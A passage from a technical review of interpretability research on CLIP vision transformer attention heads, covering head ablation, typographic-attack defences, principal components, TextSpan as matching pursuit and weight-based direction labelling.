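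Overall accuracy also rose, from 73.1 to 84.2 per cent in ViT-L and by about 7 points in the other two models. (The caption to these figures describes the operation as zeroing, while the main text describes mean-ablation.) Gandelsman and colleagues didn't report how well the models without location heads perform on an unrelated task, such as recognising ordinary objects, so the test provides little evidence about selectivity.

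Balasubramanian and colleagues repeated the experiment but chose the components automatically. They rebuilt the dataset without backgrounds that already contained birds, since those make some labels wrong. For each model, they mean-ablated the ten components most associated with location but not with the bird classes. Worst-group and average accuracy rose in every model. Excluding components tied to birds is sensible, because deleting a head that encodes both the bird and its background could also remove information about the bird. *Debiasing CLIP* (2025) applies the same idea to gender as well as backgrounds, and aims to narrow the performance gap between images where the spurious cue helps the model and images where it misleads it.

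### Removing heads by consistency score

Madasu and colleagues chose which heads to remove by their CCS rather than by a single concept. They set the attention weights of these heads to zero, so the heads had no output. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories, with the number of removed heads in brackets.

| Model | Intact (%) | Heads scoring 5 removed (%) | Heads scoring 0 or 1 removed (%) |
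|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI ViT-B-32 | 75.68 | 71.31 (8) | 73.61 (4) |
| DataComp ViT-B-32 | 72.07 | 70.50 (11) | 70.43 (8) |
| OpenAI ViT-B-16 | 78.10 | 63.93 (10) | 76.44 (4) |
| LAION ViT-B-16 | 82.82 | 78.91 (13) | 75.38 (6) |
| OpenAI ViT-L-14 | 86.94 | 86.29 (16) | 85.97 (11) |
| LAION ViT-L-14 | 88.29 | 86.48 (21) | 88.19 (3) |

Madasu and colleagues conclude that removing high-scoring heads consistently does serious damage to the model, while removing low-scoring heads does very little. On CIFAR-10, three of the six models don't follow this pattern. The clearest exception is the LAION ViT-B-16, where removing six low-scoring heads caused a drop of 7.4 points and removing 13 high-scoring heads caused a drop of 3.9.

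On two other datasets, CIFAR-100 and Food-101, removing the high-scoring heads lowered accuracy more than removing the comparison set in all six models. But the sets differ in size, most of all in the LAION ViT-L, where one has 21 heads and the other has 3. We would expect removing the larger set to lower accuracy more, whatever the scores mean. In OpenAI's ViT-B-32, CIFAR-10 accuracy falls by about half a point per head removed for both sets.

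For a fairer comparison, the same paper removes an equal number of randomly chosen heads that don't score 5, and averages the results over five draws. Removing the high-scoring heads does more damage on all three datasets. This supports the claim that high-scoring heads matter more than others, although the paper doesn't report the spread across the random draws or which layers those heads came from. The result doesn't show that any label is right, because the high-scoring set mixes heads for colours, places, animals and other things.

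Removing the heads for one concept at a time gives more direct evidence. The Country-211 task is to identify which of 211 countries a photograph comes from. Removing the location heads from a ViT-B-16 cut its accuracy on this task from 22.81 to 14.09 per cent. Removing heads for unrelated concepts had little effect.

The model is OpenAI's ViT-B-16, as its starting accuracy shows. Only one of its ten high-scoring heads is labelled "Locations" (L11.H6, counting from 0), and two more are labelled "Settings". Removing all ten lowered accuracy to 10.72 per cent, so the location heads account for nearly three-quarters of that loss. If Madasu and colleagues removed only L11.H6, this is one of the strongest results for any single head in CLIP. However, they refer to "location heads" in the plural and don't list the ones they removed.

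Results for OpenAI's ViT-L give some indirect support. Nine of its 16 high-scoring heads have the label "Locations". Removing all 16 lowered accuracy by 8.7 points on Country-211 but only 0.65 on CIFAR-10. Removing its 11 low-scoring heads lowered accuracy on Country-211 by 1.3 points.

The evidence for object heads is weaker. Removing object heads from a ViT-B-32 lowered its CIFAR-10 accuracy from 87.6 to 86.02 per cent, while removing location heads lowered it to 87.02 and removing colour heads to 87.22. If this is OpenAI's model, it has three high-scoring object heads, two location heads and one colour head, so accuracy fell more when more heads were removed.

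These baselines also conflict with the table, where the two ViT-B-32 models start at 75.68 and 72.07 per cent. For a ViT-L-14, the text gives 92.1 per cent, but the table gives 86.94 and 88.29. Different prompts or test images could explain the discrepancies, but the paper doesn't address them. A gap of 12 points makes it hard to rely much on effects of 0.4 to 1.6 points. The Country-211 baseline does match the table.

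### Social bias

Madasu and colleagues also tested whether high-scoring heads contribute to social bias. They gave each model prompts for 104 occupations, such as "A photo of biologist", and examined which faces matched best. They measured bias with MaxSkew, which rises as one race or gender becomes more over-represented among the top matches.

On FairFace, a collection of face photographs, removing the high-scoring heads lowered the skew in 11 of 12 comparisons.

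| Model | Race skew | Gender skew |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI ViT-B-32 | 61.75 → 60.47 | 41.24 → 41.11 |
| DataComp ViT-B-32 | 49.20 → 48.32 | 21.35 → 20.97 |
| OpenAI ViT-B-16 | 64.61 → 55.55 | 40.19 → 38.21 |
| LAION ViT-B-16 | 59.21 → 56.72 | 43.55 → 43.11 |
| OpenAI ViT-L-14 | 59.28 → 59.75 | 34.70 → 32.23 |
| LAION ViT-L-14 | 61.92 → 55.59 | 43.02 → 39.17 |

On the first dataset, skew fell in every case except race skew in OpenAI's ViT-L, which rose slightly, although the paper's text describes the reduction as consistent across all models. Four of the reductions were smaller than one point. On a second dataset, SocialCounterfactuals, gender skew fell from 4.05 to 1.22 in OpenAI's ViT-B-32 but rose from 0.81 to 2.03 in its ViT-B-16.

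Madasu and colleagues' tables don't support their claim that the high-scoring heads are the primary contributors to social bias, because they include no results for removing random or low-scoring heads. That comparison is especially important here because damaging a model can itself lower skew. A model that ranked faces at random would show almost none. The largest fall in race skew was in OpenAI's ViT-B-16, which also lost the most accuracy on CIFAR-10. The LAION ViT-L is better evidence for their claim, as its race skew fell by 6 points while its CIFAR-10 accuracy fell by less than 2.

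### Heads that respond to writing

If someone sticks a note reading "Goose" on a picture of a cat, CLIP may classify the picture as a goose. This is called a typographic attack. It is a good way to test whether heads labelled as text-reading do read text, because removing such heads should restore the right answer on attacked pictures without changing the answers on ordinary ones.

In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) first located where information about written words in an image enters the class token. They trained simple classifiers to predict either the object or the written word from the class token at each layer. Object information built up gradually, while word information appeared abruptly in the second half of the network. The attention stages added the word information, and the MLPs tended to make it harder for the classifiers to decode.

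They then put text at the bottom of 10,000 photographs and measured what share of each head's attention to patches fell on the text. In ViT-B, a few heads scored more than two standard deviations above the mean, all in the second half of the model. The method goes through the heads from the highest score down and adds a head to the removal list if removing it improves accuracy on attacked images. It stops when accuracy on clean images has dropped by 1 per cent, or after rejecting ten heads in a row.

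The listed heads made up at most 10.1 per cent of a model's heads. Removing these heads raised accuracy on attacked ImageNet-100 pictures by 17 to 22 percentage points across five OpenCLIP models. Some gain on these pictures was guaranteed because the search for the heads had used attacked pictures of the same kind, but removing the heads also worked as a defence on photographs of real objects with handwritten notes.

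Hufe and colleagues also varied the strength of the intervention. As they gradually shifted the class token's attention from the patches to itself, the attack weakened. When they shifted attention back to the patches, the attack grew stronger. This graded response is better evidence than a single on/off comparison.

Attention is only an indirect guide to what a head copies, so Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, score that as well. They take a random direction in the head's output space and give each patch the value

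A (V − F)

Here A is the attention weight on the patch, V is how far the information copied from the patch points along the direction, and F is the attention-weighted average of V over all positions. Suppose a head divides its attention equally between a patch with lettering, where V is 3, and a patch with fur, where V is 1. F is then 2, so the lettering gets 0.5 × (3 − 2) = 0.5 and the fur gets 0.5 × (1 − 2) = −0.5, even though their attention weights are the same.

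The method discards negative values and compares the average for text patches with the average for the other patches, which gives a score between 0 and 1. It averages this score over many directions and over 1,280 images with added text. It then searches the last fifth of the layers and selects heads that score well above the others in their layer, by default one standard deviation above the mean. In those heads, it makes the class token attend only to itself.

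A few heads can greatly affect how well ViT-H classifies RTA-100, a set of 1,000 attacked images. The intact model classified 53.4 per cent of them correctly.

| Threshold (standard deviations) | Heads suppressed | Attacked images (%) | Answers naming the written word (%) | Clean ImageNet-100 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 66.5 | 27.1 | 83.9 |
| 1 | 15 | 76.3 | 15.4 | 83.3 |
| 0.5 | 24 | 75.9 | 14.0 | 83.2 |

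Removing four of the 512 heads gave more than half of the best gain without lowering the score on clean images, which was 83.8 for the intact model. Across the five models, the score on clean images fell by about half a point on average.

In their other 2026 paper, on label-free localization, Liu and colleagues replace the random directions with learned ones. For each head in the last fifth of the layers, they train a small network to rewrite the head's output as a combination of features, with only a few active at once. They score these features with the text score described above and with a Clarity Score, which is the average similarity between the images that activate a feature most. Features for objects are activated by similar images, while features for text are activated by images of a perfume bottle, a street sign and a book cover, which have only lettering in common. A head whose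 features have unusually low clarity is therefore likely to be a text head, and researchers can find it without labels or added text.

Suppressing the heads with low clarity raised average accuracy across five models from 55.1 to 69.9 per cent on RTA-100, and from 45.6 to 82.4 per cent on photographs of household objects with sticky notes. The largest gain was 46.9 points, for ViT-H on the sticky-note photographs. Average accuracy on clean images fell from 81.5 to 80.5 per cent, and the largest model accounted for most of this, with a drop of 3.3 points. Suppressing a head only when its output was unusually large reduced the average drop to 0.2 points and kept most of the gains.

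This paper also has the best control of any of these studies. For each model, Liu and colleagues drew 20 random sets of heads and suppressed them in the same way as the chosen set. Each random set had as many heads as the chosen set and came from the same late layers. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on ImageNet-100 pictures with and without misleading text.

| Model | Attacked: chosen heads | Attacked: random, mean | Attacked: random, best of 20 | Clean: chosen heads | Clean: random, mean |
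|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | +18.6 | −5.1 | +11.8 | −0.4 | −11.6 |
| ViT-L/14 | +14.6 | −0.8 | +11.7 | −0.3 | −8.2 |
| ViT-H/14 | +23.3 | +7.9 | +16.5 | −0.5 | −4.3 |
| ViT-g/14 | +18.5 | +4.8 | +16.4 | −0.8 | −3.9 |
| ViT-bigG/14 | +12.8 | −3.7 | +12.6 | −3.3 | −8.9 |

In every model, removing the chosen heads gave higher accuracy on attacked images than removing any of 20 random sets, though the margin was only 0.2 points in the largest model. It also reduced accuracy on clean images far less than removing a random set did on average, so the model can do without these heads when recognising objects. In ViT-L, removing random sets changed accuracy on attacked images by anywhere from −45.3 to +11.7 points, so the best of five random draws, which the Waterbirds test used, is a poor guide to the usual effect of random removal.

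The same control weakens the evidence for a related result. In the earlier of the two papers, Liu and colleagues reported that suppressing text heads helps larger models that answer questions about pictures, with an average gain of 1.5 points for Gemma-3 12B. They later found that suppressing one random set of heads in that model worked as well as suppressing the chosen heads on the easy and medium questions. Suppressing the chosen heads worked better only on the hard questions, by 28 correct answers out of 3,166.

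The name "text-reading" may also overstate what these heads do. Replacing the added words with scrambled letter shapes left the ranking of heads almost unchanged in ViT-B (rank correlation 0.98) and fairly similar in ViT-H (0.79), so the score identifies heads that respond to the look of writing, whether or not it forms words. In ViT-B, rankings based on a blank or solid border predicted the effect of suppressing each head about as well as rankings based on real text, so some of its "text" heads may respond to borders in general. However, some features within these heads respond to particular words, so the heads don't only detect the presence of writing.

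TextSpan's phrases would have missed several of these heads. Judging by their descriptions, Liu and colleagues use the same OpenCLIP models, and they also count from 0, so the head numbers should match. Their two examples of text features in ViT-L both come from L23.H13, whose TextSpan phrases mostly suggest artistic style. In ViT-B, the suppressed heads include L11.H11, which Madasu and colleagues label "Letters", but also L10.H7, which they label "Expressions". Liu and colleagues don't print the full list of heads for ViT-L, so it is unclear whether it includes the letter head, L22.H8.

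### Redundancy and general damage

The text heads in ViT-B show how redundancy can hide a head's role. In one image, L10.H7 detected the written word "cauliflower", while L11.H11 detected only part of it. In another, L11.H11 detected "pot" and L10.H7 did not. If an experimenter removed either head alone, the model would still recognise some words, so the experimenter might underestimate the role of both heads.

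Redundancy can also make a search that tests one head at a time miss relevant heads. If two heads carry exactly the same text information, removing the first brings no improvement because the second still supplies the word. The procedure in *Dyslexify* would therefore put the first back, then reject the second for the same reason. Choosing heads by score and suppressing them together avoids this. That may be one reason why the later methods reached about 76 per cent on RTA-100 with ViT-H, compared with 68.3 per cent for *Dyslexify*, although the methods also score heads differently.

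General damage to the model causes the opposite error, making a head look more specialised than it is. Later layers were trained with the outputs of every head, so setting some of those outputs to zero gives them inputs unlike any in training. Accuracy is likely to fall first on hard tasks. Choosing among 211 countries involves more near-ties, where slight damage can change the answer, than choosing among ten CIFAR categories, so general damage could look like a specific loss of geography.

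An improvement after heads are removed is harder to explain as damage to the model, which is part of the appeal of the Waterbirds and typographic tests. But improvements can still happen by chance, as happened with the best random sets. On Oxford-Pets, a set of cat and dog photographs, the LAION ViT-L improved from 54.1 to 56.1 per cent without its high-scoring heads and to 57.2 per cent without its low-scoring ones, and the heads' labels gave no reason to expect either gain.

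## Is the whole head the right unit to interpret?

Disabling a head removes everything it does. In a ViT-B, for example, the head that Madasu and colleagues label "Expressions" also detects written words, so disabling it to stop a typographic attack removes its other contributions too. For such a head, the useful unit may be a direction in its output that represents one concept. The useful unit may also be larger than a head, even for the same head, if several heads each supply part of a concept and only their sum is interpretable.

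### Principal components and intrinsic dimension

PCA ranks the directions in which a head's outputs vary. The first principal component is the direction with the most variance, and each later one is the direction with the most remaining variance at right angles to those before it. If a head encoded a single quantity, such as brightness, its first component would explain nearly all the variance, and we could describe the head by describing that one direction.

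Basile and colleagues ran 80,000 ImageNet images through five ViT-L models: OpenAI's CLIP, OpenCLIP, BLIP (another image-text model) and two vision transformers trained without text. On average, the first component explained about 50 per cent of a head's variance in the early layers and about 10 per cent in the late ones. The heads researchers have named are in the late layers, so the first component typically leaves about nine-tenths of their variance unexplained. Ten per cent is still about six times the share each direction would have if a head's variance were spread evenly over 64 dimensions.

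Basile and colleagues also estimated intrinsic dimension, the smallest number of variables that describe the points adequately. This can be lower than the number of principal components. For example, if a head placed hues on a circle, one variable, the angle, would describe every point, but PCA would need two components because a circle doesn't fit on a line. They therefore compared the number of components needed for 99 per cent of the variance with an estimate from TwoNN, which uses each point's distances to its two nearest neighbours and also works for points that lie on a curve.

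The two estimates were close in the early layers. In later layers the PCA count kept rising, while the TwoNN estimate peaked and then fell. The outputs of late heads therefore vary in fewer ways than the PCA count suggests, but they lie along curved surfaces that a few straight directions fit badly. This limits TextSpan, which describes outputs using only straight directions.

A head can need many components and still have only one subject. For example, a head that gave each letter of the alphabet its own direction would need about 25 components, all of them for letters. Finding out whether a head covers several subjects therefore requires knowing what its separate directions represent.

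### TextSpan as a form of matching pursuit

Matching pursuit approximates a signal using entries from a fixed dictionary. Like TextSpan, it repeatedly chooses an entry and subtracts that entry's contribution. The orthogonal version also refits the coefficients of all the chosen entries after each choice. Simultaneous Orthogonal Matching Pursuit (SOMP) does this for many signals at once, using the same entries for all of them. If the signals are a head's outputs and the dictionary is the description pool, SOMP is nearly the same as TextSpan.

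One apparent difference is that TextSpan subtracts each chosen direction from the phrases as well as from the outputs, while SOMP leaves its dictionary unchanged. Basile and colleagues prove that this doesn't affect which phrases the algorithms choose. Suppose both have chosen the same phrases so far, leaving the same remainder R of an output. Any phrase vector t splits into a part inside the space of the chosen phrases and a part at right angles to that space:

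t = t_in + t_out

TextSpan keeps only t_out, but the remainder R is orthogonal to every phrase already chosen, so t_in·R = 0 and t·R = t_out·R. Both algorithms therefore compute the same scores, pick the same next phrase and leave the same remainder.

TextSpan and SOMP still differ in two ways. Only TextSpan first projects the phrases onto the head's space. It also ranks phrases by the variance of their scores, whereas SOMP ranks them by the sum of the absolute scores. Suppose one phrase scores 3, −3, 0 and 0 on four images, and another scores 2, −2, 2 and −2. TextSpan ranks the first higher (a variance of 4.5 against 4), and SOMP ranks the second higher (a sum of 8 against 6). TextSpan therefore tends to rank phrases higher when they have extreme scores on a few images.

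The theory of matching pursuit largely carries over to TextSpan. The standard guarantees that a greedy search will find the right entries require a dictionary whose entries are not too similar, and thousands of captions in 64 dimensions can't meet that condition. More than one list of phrases can therefore approximate the same head well.

### How well the first component matches TextSpan's list

Basile and colleagues tested whether TextSpan mostly describes a head's first component. For each head in the last four layers of OpenCLIP's ViT-L, they ran TextSpan on the head's whole output and orthogonal matching pursuit on the first component alone, taking five phrases from each. They then compared the similarity of the two sets with the average similarity between TextSpan's phrases and the whole pool of phrases.

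For the letter head, L22.H8, the similarity was almost five standard deviations from the average, and the two lists were nearly the same. For L20.H8, the lists differed substantially and shared only a loose theme. A single direction therefore accounts for the letter head's label, while any role L20.H8 has is spread over several directions.

They repeated the comparison for the second component.

| Head | TextSpan, whole output | Second component only |
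|---|---|---|
| L22.H8 | letters F, V, D, T and X | letters G and J, Monument Valley, a fantasy world, a labyrinth |
| L21.H11 | Cyprus, Ontario, Rio de Janeiro, Arizona desert, Scottish highlands | Hungary, Californian vineyards, a woodland refuge, Australian rainforest, Canadian Rockies |
| L23.H2 | a grouse, a penguin, a magnolia, dogs, cats | a capacitor, a spiky texture, a wolf, an ant, a spirograph-like shape |
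| L20.H8 | Galápagos Islands, Norway, "Evocative beauty", "Vibrant urban energy", a skirt | Swiss chocolate factories, Mayan-inspired designs, a minimalist urban scene, an oceanside scene, a cultural ceremony |

The geolocation head, L21.H11, keeps its theme fairly well, but the second component of the animal head, L23.H2, may have more to do with spiky outlines than with animals. Only seven of the 64 heads scored above two standard deviations on the second component. L22.H0, the head for woven and quilted patterns, scored highest at 3.73.

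The table's middle column comes from a new run of TextSpan, so it also happens to test whether the algorithm's output is repeatable. For L22.H8 and L23.H2, all five phrases match Gandelsman and colleagues' published catalogue. Three of the five match for L21.H11, and only one does for L20.H8. Four heads are too few to generalise from, but it would make sense for muddled lists to be less repeatable than coherent ones, and rerunning TextSpan on different images would be an easy way to check.

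A head's role can also depend on which token it updates. All the lists so far, including the one behind the label "letter head" for L22.H8, describe what a head writes to the class token. When Basile and colleagues examined what L22.H8 writes to the patches, the first component had phrases about landscapes, the pyramids, an irregular shape and italic text. Letters (L and Y) appeared clearly only in the second component. Of all the heads in the last four layers, L22.H8 had the least similar components for the class token and the patches.

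### Do the directions stay the same on other images?

Principal components depend on the images, so they are useful as units only if they recur across datasets. Basile and colleagues compared the components of each head on ImageNet with those on 13 other sets, including sketches, satellite images, road signs, handwritten digits and random noise. They paired the most similar components and combined the pairs into a single score:

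similarity = √( Σ s_n² / Σ (w_n w′_n)² )

Here w_n and w′_n are the strengths of the n-th component in the two datasets, and s_n is the cosine similarity of the n-th pair multiplied by the strengths of its two members. A score of 1 means the directions and their strengths match.

Suppose a head has a colour direction and a lettering direction, with strengths 3 and 1 on photographs but 1 and 3 on scanned documents. Both sets of images have the same two directions, but the score is only √(18/82), or 0.47. A low score can therefore reflect a change in how the images vary, even if the head works exactly as before.

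In early layers the components were almost identical across datasets. Similarity fell with depth, and in the last layers only a few heads per dataset stood out. Their roles fit the datasets' content. The season head, L22.H7, scored high on sets with outdoor scenery, and the number head, L23.H10, scored high on both sets of digits. L22.H11, which deals with shades of grey, differed greatly between ImageNet and a set of black-and-white sketches, probably because the sketches do not vary in colour.

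Basile and colleagues describe the roles of specialised heads as surprisingly stable. Their results support this most strongly for early layers, where heads mostly detect low-level patterns and have no concept labels. For late heads, the evidence is a few cases that match the heads' known labels.

### What reweighting the components gains

If a component is a meaningful unit, turning individual components up or down should improve accuracy more than adjusting whole heads. Basile and colleagues tried both on ten classification datasets. The table gives average accuracy for OpenCLIP's ViT-L.

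| Change to the model | Trained weights | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 70 |
| Keep only a random 5% of heads | 0 | 33 |
| Keep only the best 5% of heads | 0 | 71–73 |
| One weight per head | 384 | 84 |
| One weight per component of the final image vector | 768 | 84 |
| One weight per main component of each head | 13,200 | 91 |
| One weight per component of every head and MLP | 43,000 | 92 |
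| A linear map of the final image vector | 590,000 | 91 |

The third row shows the most striking result for whole heads: 19 of the 384 heads, with everything else set to zero, classify as well as the full model on average. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, they score 84 to 85 per cent when the selection takes the task into account, compared with 54 per cent for the full model. They are slightly worse than the full model at recognising scenes.

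Using components instead of whole heads raises accuracy from 84 to 91 per cent. The component method, which Basile and colleagues call ResiDual, matches the linear map with far fewer trained weights. But it trains 34 times as many weights as the whole-head version on labelled examples of the task, so it would probably have gained some accuracy whatever the directions meant. Training the same number of weights on random perpendicular directions in each head would show how much the principal components themselves contribute. Accuracy was almost the same whether the components were computed from each task's own images or from ImageNet, which could mean that the components are stable or that the exact choice of directions matters little.

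Explaining 90 per cent of each head's variance takes 13,200 components in total, or about 34 per head. One phrase, or five, can't describe a typical head completely.

### Finding directions in the weights

Gentile and colleagues look for directions in the value-output matrix instead of in a head's outputs. Their method, SITH (Semantic Inspection of Transformer Heads), splits the matrix using singular value decomposition (SVD):

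W = Σ_i σ_i u_i v_iᵀ

Each term has a reading direction u_i, a writing direction v_i and a strength σ_i, called the singular value. When the head attends to a token x, the i-th term measures how far x points along u_i, multiplies the result by σ_i, and writes that amount of v_i. The reading directions are at right angles to one another, as are the writing directions. A ViT-L head has 64 such terms, so the last four layers have 4,096.

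The next step is to put each writing direction into words. SITH projects it into the shared image-text space and approximates it by a sum of concepts with positive coefficients. The concepts come from ConceptNet, which supplies more than 1.3 million of them. (Although SITH works from the weights, it uses images in one place: it subtracts the average image vector of a large photo collection, to correct for the way CLIP keeps images and texts in separate regions of the space.)

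Ordinary matching pursuit would choose whichever concept best explains the remainder, which often gives an accurate but disjointed list. Gentile and colleagues' variant, Coherent Orthogonal Matching Pursuit (COMP), adds a reward for resembling the concepts already chosen:

score(g) = r·g + (λ/|S|) Σ_{s∈S} g·s

Here g is a candidate concept, r is the unexplained part of the direction, S is the set of concepts chosen so far, and λ sets how much weight coherence gets. With λ = 0, COMP is ordinary matching pursuit with positive coefficients.

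Suppose COMP has already chosen "scarlet" and λ is 0.3. "Telephone" has a similarity of 0.30 to the remainder and 0.1 to "scarlet", so it scores 0.30 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.33. "Crimson" has a similarity of only 0.20 to the remainder but 0.8 to "scarlet", so it scores 0.20 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.44. COMP therefore chooses "crimson", even though "telephone" matches the remainder better.

The resulting descriptions can be specific. The strongest direction of L23.H8, a colour head, gets "pink red", "red telephone", "red and white factors", "scarlet reds" and "red background". The strongest direction of L22.H7, the season head, gets "late december", "winterwear", "barren trees in winter", "winter buds" and "winter in valley". The strongest direction of L20.H4 gets "two girls", "doublepack", "two combatants", "comedy duos" and "two credit cards". TextSpan's phrases for L20.H4 nearly all mention people, so "two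 credit cards" supports the idea that the head responds to number rather than to people.

The method also makes L23.H11, whose TextSpan list was mixed, look more coherent. The head's strongest writing directions correspond to different letters, such as C, M and S, and the best-matching photographs contain watermarks with those letters. Most ImageNet photographs contain little text, which may be why letters didn't dominate the TextSpan list.

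The top five writing directions of L23.H8 correspond to red, purple, blue, orange and a mixture of yellow and blue. An experimenter can reasonably treat this head as a unit to remove colour information, but needs the separate directions to remove only red.

### Are the directions purer than the heads?

SVD doesn't guarantee that each direction stands for one concept. Gentile and colleagues label one direction of L23.H0, the materials head, "steel + drink". One reason for such mixtures is that SVD forces its directions to be at right angles, even if the concepts' directions aren't. Another is that the decomposition isn't unique when directions have equal strength. If a head wrote "red" and "winter" with equal strength, SVD could just as correctly return "red plus winter" and "red minus winter".

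Like TextSpan's phrases, COMP's words describe only one end of a direction, not what the head writes when a token points away from u_i.

Gentile and colleagues measured the fidelity of the descriptions, meaning how closely the weighted sum of concepts matches the direction of the original vector. They also asked a language model, GPT-5-mini, to rate how coherent each set of concepts was. Listing the nearest concepts gave coherent sets that reconstructed the vector poorly. Ordinary matching pursuit with positive coefficients reconstructed it well but gave less coherent sets, while COMP balanced coherence and fidelity. No method fully reconstructed every direction, even with 50 concepts. Still, replacing all the writing directions in the last layer with their reconstructions reduced accuracy only negligibly on ImageNet and on datasets of cars, flowers and pets.

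The coherence ratings are weak evidence that the directions are coherent, because COMP selects for coherence. A direction that stood for both red and telephones could get five phrases about red, and the judge would give them the top coherence rating. Fidelity is the check on this, and it was lower in the earlier layers of the four.

In the picture test, the retrieved photographs generally fitted the words. A match confirms that the direction represents what the words describe. It similarly doesn't show that this head added it to the class token, because the test ranks photographs by their class token at that layer, which also contains the output of every earlier component.

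### What a head can write and what it does write

A head's weights show what it can write, but its actual output also depends on which tokens it attends to and what they contain, as Gentile and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. Suppose a head has a red direction of strength 5 and a winter direction of strength 2. If a token scores 0.1 on the red direction and 0.8 on the winter one, the head writes 0.5 of red and 1.6 of winter. It writes about three times as much winter as red, even though red ranks first in the weights. If no ordinary photograph ever scored high on red, the head would make little use of its strongest direction.

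TextSpan has the opposite weakness, since it can miss anything that doesn't vary across its images. A label rests on independent evidence when the two methods agree, as they do on the colours of L23.H8. If they disagree, as on L23.H11, the next step is to feed the model pictures that contain the suspected concept.

### Removing directions instead of heads

Gentile and colleagues also repeated the Waterbirds test on OpenCLIP's ViT-L. GPT-5-mini rated each of the 4,096 directions from 1 to 5 by how closely its concepts related to background or location. The researchers then set the strength of every direction rated 3 or higher to zero.

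| What they removed | Overall accuracy (%) | Worst group (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.5 | 47.9 |
| Random directions, average of five runs | 72.0 | 45.1 |
| Whole location heads, chosen with TextSpan | 81.8 | 68.0 |
| Background directions | 82.7 | 70.6 |

Removing the same number of random directions is a good control, and it lowers accuracy slightly. The labels therefore identify directions that carry background information.

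The advantage over removing whole heads is less certain, at 2.6 points on the worst group, and the two methods also choose what to remove differently. Gentile and colleagues set the heads' outputs to zero to make the comparison even. The original test, which Gandelsman and colleagues describe as mean-ablation, reached 72.9 per cent on the worst group, higher than either method in the table. How a component is removed may therefore matter as much as its size.

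Other edits to single directions had small effects. Strengthening the directions relevant to a task and weakening the rest raised accuracy by 1.0 point on flowers, 0.8 on textures and 0.3 on aircraft. Another edit suppressed directions related to unsafe content, to make the model retrieve a safe picture even for an unsafe caption. The safe picture appeared in the top ten for 29.5 per cent of unsafe captions, up from 29.3 per cent. Editing a direction with a convincing label can therefore make little difference, perhaps because other parts of the model carry the same information.

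### Concepts spread over several heads

Examining heads one at a time can't reveal a concept that exists only in the sum of several heads' outputs. Suppose two heads write to a space where the first number stands for "red" and the second for "dog".

| Picture | Head A | Head B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red barn | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, −0.5) | (1, 0) |
| Brown dog | (0.5, 0.5) | (−0.5, 0.5) | (0, 1) |

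Head A writes the same vector for the barn and the dog, so on its own it would be described as a mixed head. The sum of the outputs of heads A and B separates the barn from the dog perfectly. Without head B, the model couldn't tell them apart, although B has no clean label either. If the heads were redundant, the model could still tell them apart after losing either one.

Researchers call this arrangement attention superposition, after the broader idea that a network can store more concepts than it has components by overlapping them. Most of the evidence comes from language models. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*, studied how a model completes "The Colosseum is in the country of". Some heads attend to "Colosseum" and promote facts about it, such as Italy and Rome. Others attend to "country" and promote many countries, whatever the landmark. Both kinds promote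 Italy, so it scores highest when the model adds up their outputs, although most of the heads could not have produced it alone.

*Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) gave an early count of heads that do more than one task. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a vector as a sum of a few active features, as Liu and colleagues' small networks did for text heads. Kissane and colleagues trained one on the combined output of the heads in each layer of GPT-2 small, a language model with 144 heads, and inspected the ten features most strongly tied to each head. All ten were closely related for only 14 heads. They concluded that about 90 per cent of the heads do at least two different tasks.

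This estimate depends on human judgement of ten features per head, and Kissane and colleagues note that they may have missed patterns connecting the features. They confirmed one case without the autoencoder by showing that removing head 10.2 hurt performance more than removing any other head in its layer on two unrelated tasks, copying digits and completing web addresses.

Kissane and colleagues also found that two heads which looked like duplicates have different roles. Both continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text, but one does so mainly when at least two preceding words match, while the other does so even when only one matches. The five colour heads in CLIP's ViT-L could differ in a similar way, which would make them less redundant than they appear from their labels.

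*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measures how widely a single function spreads across the attention heads of Pythia-160M, another small language model. It trains a replacement for each attention layer, with about 6,000 tiny heads instead of the original 12. Each tiny head can write in only one direction, and only 64 are active for any token. The paper then calculates how much each original head contributes to each tiny head.

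Their main text gives about 25 per cent as the share of units spread over several original heads, but their appendix gives about half. In the appendix, a unit counts as spread if no single head supplies more than 90 per cent of it. About a quarter of the units need two heads to pass that mark, and another quarter need three or more, so the lower figure would fit a stricter definition, such as one requiring three or more heads. One unit, which helps the model repeat the word "you", draws almost equally on two heads that both continue repeated sequences. A unit can therefore be spread over heads with the same general role, and spreading doesn't always produce the muddle in the barn and dog example.

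### What carries over to vision

Heads in a vision transformer add their outputs to the residual stream in the same way, so one head could carry several concepts, or several heads could share one concept. Either arrangement would produce mixed TextSpan lists like the 34 in OpenCLIP's ViT-L.

The percentages for GPT-2 small don't apply to vision transformers. That model predicts the next word, and many of its heads move a particular earlier word to the current position, which has no close counterpart in summarising a picture. Kissane and colleagues also used a different standard, requiring ten related features and examining every layer, while the finding that a quarter of CLIP's late heads have consistent descriptions is based on five phrases and the last four layers.

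Some direct evidence about groups of heads comes from Basile and colleagues, who applied SOMP to the combined output of the best 5 per cent of CLIP's heads for a task. For handwritten digits, the first phrases were about three, six and two subjects, while those for the full model's output on the same pictures were about a whirlpool of brimstone, the number 3 and playful siblings. The selected group therefore has a clearer theme than the whole model. Similar tasks, such as recognising handwritten digits, house numbers and road signs, also tended to select the same heads.

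But this selection method scores each head separately, so it favours heads that are useful alone. It would miss two heads that do well only together. Training one weight per head accounts for such combinations, and it raised average accuracy from 73 to 84 per cent, although some of that gain comes from the training itself.

Liu and colleagues used sparse features to find text heads, but they trained a separate network for each head, so those features can't settle the question either. Training one network on the summed output of a whole CLIP layer, and counting how many heads supply 90 per cent of each feature, would give a figure comparable to the one for Pythia. Removing those heads one at a time would then distinguish concepts spread across heads from concepts duplicated in several heads, because losing any part of a spread concept does some damage.

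## Do vision transformers trained without text have such heads?

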